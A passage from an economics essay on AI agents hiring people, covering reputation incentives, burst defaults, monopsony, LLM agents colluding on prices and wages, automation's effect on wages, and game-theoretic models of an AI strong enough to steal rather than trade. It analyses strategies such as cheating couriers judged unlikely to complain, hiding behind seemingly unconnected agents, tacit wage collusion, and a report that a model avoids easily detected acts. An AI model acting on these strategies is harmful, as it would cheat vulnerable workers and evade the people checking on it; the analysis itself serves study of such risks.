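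Friedman and Resnick propose a way to limit name changes without revealing who anyone is. An intermediary checks a person's real identity and gives her exactly one pseudonym for each "arena", such as a particular marketplace. The intermediary uses a technique called a blind signature, so it doesn't learn which pseudonym is hers. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature appears on a letter the signer never reads. The person can build a reputation under the pseudonym but can't replace it if she cheats.

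If an arena covers every hiring site, a person's bad record follows her to all of them, but people can also connect more of what she does. Some people might lend or sell their one pseudonym, though Friedman and Resnick expect most to be reluctant to let others use their true identities. For AI agents, the limit of one pseudonym would have to apply to operators, because an operator can create as many agents as it likes. All of an operator's agents would then share one record, so a default by any of them would count against the rest.

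Such a pseudonym would give the operator a reputation, so couriers could see that it had cheated someone and refuse to work for it. But the courier who lost her $40 still wouldn't know whom to sue.

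## What changes when an agent deals with thousands of people at once?

An operator that keeps one name may hire one courier a month or ten thousand. If its agent hires N couriers every month, the operator has N times as much future business to lose by defaulting on them all as it would with one courier, but it also has N times as much in wages to keep. N cancels, so honesty still pays when δp ≥ w/v.

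Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when meeting in many markets helps rival firms cooperate against their customers. Cai and Obara (2009), in *Firm Reputation and Horizontal Integration*, note that size has no effect in that model if all the markets are alike.

Dealing with more people can change an agent's incentives when their jobs differ. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, explain that a firm active in two markets adds up what it could gain by cheating and what it could lose across both. Suppose the parcel agent also hires photographers, promising them $20 for work worth $50 to it. Paying the photographers requires a δp of at least 0.4, and paying the couriers requires at least 0.8. If δp is 0.65 and each group looks only at its own record,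 the agent pays the photographers and cheats the couriers. If cheating either group would lose it both, the agent compares $60 of wages with $100 of work, so a δp of 0.6 is enough and it pays everyone. But this works only if photographers refuse to work for an agent that has cheated couriers.

### Cheating everyone at once

The cancellation also assumes that the agent hires the same number of people every month. Suppose it has always hired one courier and paid her. One month it hires B couriers and pays none of them, and by the next month every courier has heard and refuses to work for it. The burst brings in Bv, while honest business would have been worth (v − w)/(1 − δ). The agent gains by defaulting on everyone when

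B > (v − w) / (v(1 − δ))

This threshold is a calculation for the parcel example, not a published result, though Klein and Leffler worried similarly about firms that could expand enormously before their customers caught on. With the usual $10 margin and a δ of 0.99, the threshold is 20. An agent this patient would never cheat one courier alone, but it would cheat 21 at once. At a δ of 0.95, the threshold is only four. The threshold also falls if some couriers never check records, because the agent can keep cheating them afterwards. If a tenth of them don't check, the threshold at a δ of 0.99 is about ten.

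A delivery firm that wanted to grow twentyfold in a month would need more depots, vans and supervisors, and would probably have to justify the plan to its lenders. Hadfield and Koh argue that the usual obstacles to a firm's growth may be specific to humans, who pass on information slowly and need supervision because they dislike work. Software can copy itself and whatever it has learned. An agent working at the pace of the RentAHuman account that posted a task about every 28 seconds could post more than 3,000 in a day. The site has so many applicants that the agent wouldn't soon run out of people to cheat.

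A burst is profitable only if the agent has a use for the extra work. Someone with one parcel gains nothing by hiring 21 couriers, but an agent that resells deliveries or labelled images might. A platform could also limit how fast an agent's hiring grows. If an agent could hire at most twice as many couriers as it paid last month, B could not exceed two, far below the 20 at which a burst would be worthwhile for a patient agent. Without such a limit, couriers have reason to doubt even a perfect record, because an agent planning a burst would have one too.

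### Cheating a few

An agent that defaults on everyone loses its business, but an agent with thousands of couriers may do better by cheating a few and keeping the rest.

The agent couldn't do this if couriers all left at the first complaint. With a δ of 0.9 and 1,000 fully informed couriers a month, its future profits are worth $90,000 today. Defaulting on one courier saves $40, so it would pay any courier whose complaint had more than a 1 in 2,250 chance of being heard. But couriers can't be that strict, because honest employers also get complaints when photos fail to upload or parcels go missing. Even the well-rated employers on Mechanical Turk refused payment on about 1% of tasks. At that rate, an honest agent with 1,000 couriers might get ten complaints a month.

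Cai and Obara model firms whose customers see only noisy evidence of quality. When firms merge, the merged firm has more to lose if its customers leave, and its average record is more informative because good and bad luck partly cancel out. But it can also cheat in just one of its markets, and customers may mistake this for bad luck. Under mild conditions, this is the hardest kind of cheating to deter.

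Suppose the agent defaults on three extra couriers a month and all three complain. It gets about 13 complaints instead of 10, but an honest agent's total would also vary by about three from month to month. Over a year, the expected total is 156 complaints instead of 120, a difference too large to attribute easily to chance. Someone who kept count and knew an honest agent's usual rate would probably notice.

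An agent can avoid even this if it can predict who will complain, leave a review or sue, and chooses its victims accordingly. Suppose it pays the 800 couriers most likely to make trouble and cheats the other 200, each of whom has a 2% chance of complaining. Cheating them adds $8,000 to the $10,000 profit it would have made honestly. The 200 make about four complaints and the 800 make about eight. That total of 12 is only two more than if the agent had paid everyone.

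The agent could make these predictions from how many reviews a courier has written, how she responds to a small delay, or how badly she seems to need the next job. It would then tend to cheat the people who can least afford the loss. Checking the agent's record wouldn't help them, because the record mostly describes how it treats people who complain, so raising the informed share p doesn't solve this. Payment records would be better evidence than complaints, since whoever handles the money knows which couriers received it.

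No one seems to have tested whether AI agents would pick victims this way. Andon Labs suspects that Claude Fable 5 avoids acts that are easy to detect, which is a reason to find out. Researchers could give an agent couriers whose profiles differ only in how many reviews they have written, and see which ones it pays.

### How little people will accept

An agent that keeps all its promises can still profit from its workers' weak position by promising them less. A reputation for paying in full doesn't prevent this.

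Monopsony is a buyer's power to pay less because sellers (here, workers) have few other buyers or are slow to leave. Economists measure it by the elasticity of labour supply to a single employer, which is the percentage by which the employer's workforce grows when it raises pay by 1%. In a perfectly competitive market, an employer that cut pay slightly below the going rate would lose all its workers. With an elasticity of 0.1, an employer that cuts pay by 10% loses only about 1% of them.

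*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimated an elasticity of about 0.1 on Mechanical Turk from two kinds of evidence, which the 2018 working paper by Dube and colleagues describes in detail. The first was how long about 645,000 batches of tasks stayed on the site before workers took them all. Because better-paid tasks may also be harder, Dube and colleagues used a machine-learning program to predict each batch's pay and duration from its description and other features. Batches that paid more than predicted filled only slightly faster than predicted.

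The other evidence came from five earlier experiments that varied pay at random. In three of them, the experimenters posted a simple task and asked workers whether they wanted to hear about future jobs. They then showed the same job at different rates to those who agreed, without letting them see what others were offered. One experiment offered 3, 4 or 5 cents for classifying a product review to three groups of 600 workers each. In those groups, 357, 351 and 371 workers accepted, so raising pay from 3 to 5 cents attracted only 14 more workers. In another, 52% of workers accepted a brainstorming task for no pay, and 69% accepted it for 25 cents.

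The average elasticity across the five experiments was 0.14. If the elasticity is ε, an employer that pays everyone the same wage maximizes profit by paying ε/(1 + ε) of what the work is worth. At 0.14, that is about 12%. Dube and colleagues use a fuller formula that also counts workers who stay for additional tasks, and conclude that employers who fully use their power pay less than 20% of what workers produce.

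These numbers don't apply directly to errands. On a $50 parcel, 12% is about $6, and no courier would spend $25 on the trip to earn it. People may do a two-minute task for almost nothing because it takes so little effort. But Mechanical Turk had many employers, and workers could see all the tasks in one place, so a choice of employers clearly isn't enough to protect pay. Dube and colleagues suggest that workers have strong tastes for particular tasks and can't easily tell which ones pay best per hour. In *Monopsony Makes it Big*, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) name the difficulty of searching for jobs and differences in workers' preferences as sources of monopsony power, along with a small number of employers.

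There is evidence that online workers do better than this. In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, Stanton and Thomas (2025) studied short-term remote work, where job seekers also far outnumber jobs. They find that workers are paid well above their costs and keep a substantial share of the gains from trade, partly because workers differ in what they offer and partly because employers find it hard to search through all the candidates.

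AI agents could remove the second of these protections. A person hiring a translator may read five applications and pick one, but an agent can read 500, interview the best fifty, and play their offers against each other. Workers' agents might also make it easier to search for jobs. It is unclear which side would gain more, but I think employers probably would on sites with a hundred applicants per job.

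### A different wage for each person

In the model that Dube and colleagues use, an employer can't pay different people different wages for the same task, which gives workers some protection. Suppose each parcel collected is worth $50 to an agent, and three couriers would collect one each for $26, $30 and $36. If the agent must pay them all the same wage, it makes the most by offering $36 and hiring all three, which earns it $42. The two cheaper couriers together get $16 more than they would have accepted. If the agent can pay each courier her own minimum, it earns $58 and none of them gets more than that minimum. The agent has broken no promise, and each courier may never learn what the others earned.

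To do this, the agent has to find out the minimum each person will accept. It could experiment on a large workforce by offering similar people different amounts, much as the researchers did on Mechanical Turk. It can also risk losing any one courier while it learns. Hadfield and Koh add that a negotiator does better when it is less eager for a deal, and that an operator can in principle choose how eager its agent is. But if both sides send reluctant agents, they may miss deals that would have benefited everyone.

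The best evidence about pay set by software comes from ride-hailing. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' pay fell and Uber's cut rose. Pay also became less predictable and more unequal, and drivers spent more time waiting for jobs. A Kellogg College (2025) summary of the research quotes the finding that the more a customer pays, the less the driver earns per minute.

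This doesn't establish that Uber sets pay according to what each driver will accept. Differences in where and when people drive could also make pay unequal. The TUC, a federation of British trade unions, believes that dynamic pay continually tests what rates workers will accept. That is plausible, but the TUC campaigns on workers' behalf, and drivers can't see how the system works. In the United States, San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* reports an estimate that Uber's share of fares had reached 40% by late 2023. Uber called such findings "wildly and historically misleading".

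How much a driver loses depends heavily on where else she can work. Caldwell and Oehlsen, in *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, combined randomised pay experiments among Uber drivers with a change in access to a competitor. Access to a single rival platform nearly doubled the elasticity of drivers' labour supply to Uber and cut the implied markdown, the share of the value of her work that a driver doesn't receive, from 68% to about 50%. Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, uses a different model and public data, and estimates that Uber's power over drivers lowers their earnings by 15%. His figure compares actual earnings with what drivers would earn if Uber lacked this power, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the markdown.

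### When the alternatives act alike

A rival platform helps couriers only if it competes for them. Suppose n agents could each use every courier in a city, but agree to pay $26 and share the couriers equally. An agent that secretly offers slightly more gets all the couriers for a month, but the others then raise their offers until no agent makes a profit. A standard calculation shows that keeping the agreement is at least as profitable as breaking it if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.9 for ten. More patient agents, those with a higher δ, are more likely to pay what they promised, but they can also more easily sustain an agreement to keep pay low.

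Most research on collusion by software has been about prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises the early work. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that programs using Q-learning, a form of trial and error, could learn to charge more than the competitive price. But these programs often needed long training, and competitors might exploit them. Language models avoid these problems, and in 2024 Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked whether they would also collude without being told to. Hadfield and Koh report that the models did, and that another study found algorithmic collusion in a real market.

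The programs may not need to threaten each other. Hadfield and Koh cite work suggesting that learning algorithms sometimes stop experimenting before finding that undercutting would be profitable. Hiring agents could get stuck on low wages in the same way.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which firms run by language models divided up a market without communicating directly. If hiring agents divided a city into districts like this, each courier would have only one employer nearby, and the agents could keep wages low without discussing them. The paper also cites research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants, which harmed consumers.

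*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier experiments mostly used identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. In its model, agents must be more patient to collude if one has worse market data than the others, because that agent can't reliably detect cheating or credibly threaten to punish it. Real employers differ in what they know, which should make wage agreements harder to maintain. But agents that differ can still collude. In Vending-Bench, models from different companies agreed on prices, though they often broke the agreements.

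These experiments concern prices, output and the division of markets. Comparable evidence about AI agents and wages seems to be lacking. Researchers could have several agents hire from the same pool of workers, first all running the same model and then running different ones, and compare the wages.

Agents that run the same model may act alike without colluding. If ten agents have the same model and the same information about a courier, they may all conclude that she would accept $26, so the ten offers she gets reflect one judgement. Hadfield and Koh similarly point out that mistakes don't average out when firms all use copies of one agent. Suppose each of three agents has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a courier's proof of delivery. All three will reject it one time in a thousand if they decide independently, but one time in ten if they always decide alike.

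This also makes complaining riskier. One agent might mark a courier who disputes a payment as difficult, and others running the same model may read her history the same way. If she expects this, she is more likely to keep quiet, so cheating her carries less risk. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility that a developer could profit by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high together. Employers would have a similar reason to buy agents that are good at keeping wages low.

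### Larger targets

An agent's size can also help the people who deal with it. In Cai and Obara's model, large firms have an advantage where customers rarely return. Cai and Obara offer this as a reason chains are common among hotels and car-rental companies, and they cite a study of restaurant hygiene that found chains more often in tourist areas. A courier who works for an agent once is in much the same position as a tourist, and the agent's reputation among thousands of other couriers may be her best source of information. *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (Rasmusen, 2016) describes related models in which putting several products under one brand makes it easier to tell cheating from bad luck.

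People who deal with the same company can also combine their evidence. Binns and colleagues worked with the Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers get and understand data about themselves (University of Oxford, 2025). A driver looking only at her own trips might have blamed a fall in pay on a bad month. The records of 258 drivers made that explanation much less likely, and the researchers could compare them because all the drivers worked through Uber.

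Auditing is easier too. If an agent cheats a fifth of its couriers, 20 randomly chosen test couriers have about a 99% chance of including at least one victim. At $25 a trip, the test costs $500. The same test would take 20 months with an agent that hires one courier a month. If the agent cheats only 1% of its couriers, an auditor needs about 300 test couriers for a 95% chance of catching it. The test couriers must also include people the agent expects to stay quiet, because an agent that cheats only those people would pay all the others.

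When thousands of copies of an agent share a model, instructions and tools, an auditor can test some of them and learn about the rest. A company with a thousand human managers would have to check many more of them, because each may have different habits. If the audit finds a fault, the operator can correct every copy at once. However, copies with different memories or customer data may behave differently, so results from one test may not apply to all of them.

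A large operator is also more worth suing. Few people would go to court over $40, but 10,000 unpaid couriers have $400,000 at stake between them and can share the cost of a lawyer. To do that, they have to discover that they worked for the same operator. An operator that intends to cheat therefore has a reason to spread its business across many agents that seem unconnected, so that each looks too small to be worth suing.

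## What if AI agents stop needing human work?

Couriers who learn that an agent cheats can refuse to work for it, but the agent loses nothing if a machine can fetch its parcels for the same price. The incentive argument therefore depends on agents continuing to need human work. Economists have a standard reason to expect that need to continue, even if machines become better than people at everything.

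### Comparative advantage

Suppose an agent runs one machine that can collect two parcels or write 20 market reports in an hour. A person can collect one parcel or write one report in an hour. The machine is better at both tasks, but in the time it takes to collect a parcel, it could write ten reports, while the person could write only one. Economists say that the person has a comparative advantage in collecting parcels, because she gives up fewer reports for each parcel.

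If the agent pays her four reports for a parcel, both gain. The agent writes ten reports in the half hour it saves, hands over four and keeps six. She ends the hour with four reports instead of one. Any price between one and ten reports leaves both better off. If reports sell for $5 each, the agent would pay up to $50 for the parcel, the same value as in the earlier examples.

All this depends on the agent being short of machine time. Suppose it can rent as many machines as it likes for $6 an hour. If collecting a parcel takes half an hour of machine time, the agent won't pay anyone more than $3 to do it. In general, if machines can do an hour of a person's work for c dollars, an agent that pursues only its own gain will pay the person at most c dollars an hour.

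Here c is $3. If the best other use of her hour is worth $1, she still gains by collecting the parcel for $2, as the theory implies. But if she needs $10 an hour for food and rent, she can't live on the work. And if the trip costs her $25, as in the original example, she won't go.

Cheap machines also weaken the agent's reason to keep its promises, and they do this well before they replace couriers. Let the trip take an hour, so that c is also what a machine charges per parcel. When an informed courier turns down a known cheat, the parcel no longer stays at the depot. The agent sends a machine and loses c instead of the full $50. In the condition for honest dealing, c then takes the place of v, and the agent pays only if

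δp ≥ w/c

With δ and p both at 0.9, the agent was just willing to pay the $40 wage when no machine could do the job. If a machine can do it for $45, the agent defaults on that wage, even though paying the courier $40 would be cheaper than using the machine. It would still keep a promise to pay about $36. Once the machine's price, c, falls below about $31, the largest promise the agent would keep is less than the $25 that the trip costs. A courier and an agent could both gain from a deal at any c above $25, but when c is between $25 and about $31, the courier has no reason to believe the agent's offer.

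### Wages under full automation

How low c falls for most work depends on how fast machines take over tasks and how fast the economy builds more machines. Korinek and Suh (2024) model both in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, work consists of small tasks, some of which take a machine more computing power than others. Machines can do the tasks below a certain threshold, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Production needs the whole range of tasks, and more of one is little use without the others.

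Automation first raises wages and then lowers them. In the early stages, machines do the simple tasks and people concentrate on the rest, where their work becomes more valuable. Later, too many workers compete for too few remaining tasks. Labour stops being scarce, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. This can happen even when there are still many tasks that machines can't do. In one illustration, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards start to fall, eventually by about 85%.

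Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise more or less with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
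| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In the last scenario, wages recover because the economy eventually builds enough capital to make labour scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, concludes that wages may decline if automation moves too quickly, even if machines never take over every task. The scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and their figures of 5 and 20 years come from a range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in 2023.

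The results also depend on the model's other assumptions. If production needs a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even under business as usual. When that resource earns 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years. But if AI speeds up research, every worker and machine becomes more productive, and wages can grow again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects, though they expect scarce resources to eventually limit research too.

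Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks at where such an economy ends up. He assumes that computers can do all work at some finite cost, that the supply of computing power grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or running logistics. The rest is supplementary, such as crafts, hospitality and, he suspects, academic economics. In his model, computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work to people alone.

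Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people will keep any of the bottleneck work. If people collected all the parcels while machines wrote more and more reports, the shortage of couriers would eventually hold back the rest of the economy, which would do better if some machines collected parcels too. Restrepo points out that in the textbook case of two trading countries, only one has to specialise. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price.

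A person who does bottleneck work ends up earning the value of the computing power it would take to do her job, which is the ceiling on wages. Supplementary work that hasn't been automated pays less than that, because otherwise it would be worth automating. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. On the highest estimate Restrepo uses, eight billion human brains together perform roughly 10²⁸ operations a second, while computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴.

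Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group earn more than they did before AGI. Suppose some of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to. Their output there would be worth their old wages. If their work in the AGI economy were worth less than that, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their wages in the AGI economy must be at least as high as their old ones.

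As Restrepo says, the argument fails if people in the zone also need scarce resources like land and energy, because the AGI economy will bid for those too. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that the combined income from wages and such resources would still rise, but people who own no land would get none of the income from it.

The comparison is also with an economy that has no computers. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, too, wages are the same whether machines can do every task or none, and higher in between, where we are now. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite historical evidence that wages fall when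 machines mainly take over workers' most expert tasks.

### What might keep its value

The parcel jobs on RentAHuman exist because an agent without a body has to pay somebody to visit a depot. Physical work may also stay with people for some time because machines are expensive. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate for tasks that computer vision could already do. It suggests that people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The estimate covers only one technology, and it is evidence only that machines will be slow to take over such work. Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually control whatever hardware a job needs, and Korinek and Suh expect robotics to affect manual jobs much as AI affects office jobs.

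The law reserves some acts for people. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which society may choose to keep human even when machines could do them. In their model, enough such jobs would keep wages growing. But a government that held back automation to maximise wages would eventually give up almost all of the economy's potential output. The rules might not last either, because people might find it hard to defend leaving cases to human judges if AI judges proved fairer. Laws protect some jobs today, but judges and priests are a small part of the workforce, and nobody knows whether such laws would survive once they became very expensive.

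Some customers want a product or service because a person made or performed it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle is the point. Restrepo suspects that people drop this preference when the alternative is good enough, and asks whether parents would refuse to let a superhuman AI doctor treat their sick child because it lacked the human touch. The evidence on both sides is mostly examples. People still follow human chess players, decades after computers overtook them, but few players make a living from it. The demand for human work also comes from people, since an AI agent buying a chair has no obvious reason to pay extra for one that a person made. Human-made goods therefore keep their value only as long as people, or agents acting for them, have money to spend.

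In these models, owners of scarce resources do better than workers. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, its owners keep a constant share of output while wages fall to the return on capital. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power. Even if machines can do all of a person's work for less money, that person may still own the land the machines use. But this protects only people who own something scarce, and only while others respect their ownership.

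### Trading with ants

People who doubt that a very capable AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that ants could do a lot of work we would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or checking walls for leaks. By her rough estimate, a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria for $5. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

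People and ants would both gain if we could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house. Grace thinks we don't make this deal because we can't tell ants what we want or that we would give them something in return. Ants may also lack the memory and lasting identity to keep a commitment for even five minutes. An AI system can talk to people, and people can understand and remember an offer, so the main obstacle to our trading with ants wouldn't stop an AI from trading with us.

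Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this kind of argument. In his model, people keep earning because computing power always has other uses. The model also shows that ants have an advantage in the comparison with people, because they can work in places that no machine we know how to build at that price can reach. Grace accepts that people may at some point have no such skill that AI lacks.

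Trade therefore requires more than communication. The weaker side must also keep its bargains, and the stronger side must have no cheaper way to get the job done. People mostly meet the first two requirements, but whether they meet the third depends on c. If a machine can collect a parcel for less than a human courier's fares, the courier's ability to discuss the job gives an agent no reason to hire them.

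The writer Gwern Branwen objects that a lack of communication isn't what prevents trade, even with animals. People can already communicate with many species, some of which understand exchange, but they mostly own and breed those animals instead of paying them. When dogs don't do what people want, people breed dogs that do. A weaker partner can also cost more than it earns. Branwen says a research chimpanzee costs more than $20,000 a year to keep, could sell no service worth that much, and might attack its keeper at any time. He adds that some people also cost those around them more than they produce, for instance through crime.

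The same costs could put an agent off hiring people. Suppose a machine would collect a parcel for $30 and a courier would do it for $27. If there is a 1% chance that the courier steals or breaks something worth $400, the expected loss is $4, which is more than the $3 saved. The agent may also have to explain the job, check proof that it was done, and wait for a person who works far more slowly than software.

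People are much better partners than chimpanzees in this respect because they can sign contracts, buy insurance and build track records, all of which reduce the risk of hiring them. But the saving from hiring a person shrinks as machines get cheaper, so even small costs of dealing with her can end the trade before her wage reaches c.

### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), ask what would happen to a whole population that nobody needed to hire. They argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because people make them richer. A government that depends on taxes needs citizens who earn, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads and hospitals, and to listen to taxpayers. Rulers who depend on oil revenue need their citizens less, and many have invested little in them and given them little say. This is part of what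 economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect wherever it replaces workers as the main source of income.

The record of oil states is mixed, however. Norway has a lot of oil and excellent public services, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. Researchers also dispute how much oil is to blame for misrule in other oil states, since many were badly governed before they found it.

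Kuwait is a harder case for the argument. Its government gives citizens generous benefits and public jobs although it hardly taxes them. Foreigners do most of the work in private firms and receive far less. If rulers looked after people because they needed their labour, the foreigners should receive more. Citizens probably do better because they have legal and political standing, and because their rulers want to keep them loyal. People whose work has lost its value could be protected in the same way if they could still vote or cause trouble.

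The comparison with oil states may be too hopeful in another respect. Their rulers still need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, and engineers to keep the oil flowing. Sufficiently capable AI could do these jobs. Thompson and colleagues worry that inequality between workers and the owners of AI could give the owners overwhelming political power. In Restrepo's model, pay follows what workers contribute, but that might no longer hold if owners had such power, and people might need transfers to live on. Citizens of a democracy have the best chance of securing these transfers while the economy still depends on their work.

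### People who have nothing to offer

Philosophers have long discussed a moral version of the incentive argument. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier derives morality from a bargain among people who each pursue their own interests. Each person accepts limits on her conduct because she gains from living among others who accept them too. But on this view, nobody has a reason to accept limits for the sake of someone who brings nothing to the bargain. Gauthier acknowledges that animals and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

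Allen Buchanan criticised theories of this kind in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). If only people who can contribute have claims of justice, then someone too severely disabled to contribute is owed nothing. Buchanan finds this unacceptable and argues that people have rights because of their own characteristics, not because of what others can get from them. He also points out that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work. A courier who loses her job to a $3 machine is as strong and reliable as she was the year before, and it would be strange if she had lost her moral claims because of the price of machines.

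A defender of the incentive argument can accept all of this, because the argument is about how agents will behave, not what they owe anyone. But the good treatment it predicts leaves out much the same people as Gauthier's bargain does, some of them only because they are waiting, ill or out of work.

Children will be customers and perhaps workers one day, so an agent may have some reason to keep their goodwill, but not a strong one. To an agent with a monthly δ of 0.99, a dollar earned from a child in 15 years is worth about 16 cents today, and with a δ of 0.9 it is worth practically nothing. If machines will be doing the work by then, the agent can't expect to gain from the child's labour. For now, the child's parents give the agent a stronger reason to treat her well, because they buy things and would be angry if it didn't.

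If a courier is too ill to work again, an agent's only reason to help her is that future workers may hear how it treated her, as in the earlier example of the broken ankle. That reason disappears once the agent no longer needs couriers, and healthy people then have no more bargaining power as workers than ill people do.

Unemployed people with savings, a pension or benefits are still customers, and agents that want their money have a reason to treat them honestly if they can find out which agents cheat. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income out of the gains from AI, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. Either would let people keep buying things after their work had lost its value. But somebody has to make the owners of AI hand over the money, and an agent's interest in repeat business won't make them do it.

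## What if an agent is strong enough to take rather than trade?

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who live among us but are too weak to resist us or make us regret anything we do to them. He thought we would owe such creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice. They would keep their possessions only for as long as we let them.

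People may one day be as powerless against AI agents as Hume's creatures are against us. An agent that powerful wouldn't have to hire a courier or buy a landowner's field, and a bad reputation wouldn't hurt it. Hume's creatures could at least appeal to our compassion, but an agent that treats people well only for its own gain has none. It will hold back only if it would lose something by taking.

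### Four games about theft

In his work on artificial superintelligence, Thompson argues that an agent strong enough to take rather than trade would often lose a great deal by taking. He imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and needs zinc that people own. He works through four games, and people start each one in a weaker position than the last.

People can still punish theft. If the AI steals the zinc instead of buying it, people can let the theft go or pay to recover the zinc and penalise the AI, for instance by limiting its electricity or keeping a bond it posted. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. It therefore trades if it expects punishment, but it should expect punishment only if punishing costs people less than the theft did. If it costs $100 to prosecute an agent, the agent can safely steal $90 worth of zinc. Thompson accepts this and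 points out that societies already tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. In practice people might do better than in his one-off game, since a government that prosecutes one $90 theft at a loss may deter later thefts.

Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that it has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. The game now repeats without end. The AI can steal everything or skim, taking little enough that people prefer to stay. If it steals everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's territory.

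Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything, T what it gets in each period by skimming, and s what it can still get in each period after people have moved. Skimming forever is worth T / (1 − δ) today, and stealing is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI skims when δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. When δ is 0.9, skimming is worth 400 and stealing is worth 190, but when δ is 0.5, skimming is worth only 80 and stealing is worth 110.

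Moving to a rival helps people only if the rival takes less. Thompson assumes the rival does, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If the rivals agree on how much to take, as the vending agents agreed on prices, people have nowhere better to go. People also can't take a mine or a field with them when they move.

In his third game, a single AI rules everybody and people can't leave. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has reason not to ruin it, because he lives off what it produces. If the AI takes everything this year, people have little reason to mine zinc next year, so it may do better to tax them and leave them enough to keep working. The condition is the same as before, except that T is now the tax and s is what the AI can take from people who have largely given up producing. Thompson expects an AI to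 be patient enough to meet it, because software with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

However, a long life doesn't guarantee patience. If each period is a year and the AI can invest what it steals at a 50% annual return, its δ is only 0.67. An AI that can expand its resources by more than half every year would rather have 100 now than 40 a year, however long it expects to live. An AI on its way to ruling everyone might well grow that fast.

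In the last game, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. But it can take only zinc that people have already mined. People first choose whether to produce a large surplus or only what they need themselves. The AI takes any surplus. If there is none, it can rob people of the little they have, ignore them, or pay them in advance to mine more. Robbing them is worth the least to the AI. If trade is worth E and ignoring them is worth I, it pays in advance when its discount factor for the wait is at least I/E. With E at 30 and I at 15, a factor of 0.5 is enough.

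People in Thompson's game can't just keep the money the way couriers paid in advance can, because the AI is strong enough to take what they have if they don't deliver. Thompson adapts the idea from Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

### Restrained theft

Thompson concludes from these games that the worst case occurs only when people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and the AI is impatient. If any one of these conditions fails by a wide enough margin, he argues, the AI won't take everything. This overstates the effect of leaving. In the game with rivals, an impatient AI steals everything in the first period and people flee afterwards, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent the theft. Payment in advance also requires some patience. Once people can't punish an AI, they depend mainly on its patience, which they can't easily observe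 or change.

Even a patient AI doesn't treat people well. When people can't punish it and the game repeats, the AI steals with restraint but never trades, with or without rivals, because taking 40 for nothing is better than paying for zinc. This result depends on Thompson's assumption that trade earns the AI even less than robbing people who have stopped producing much. If paid people worked so much harder that the AI had more than 40 left after paying them, it would trade.

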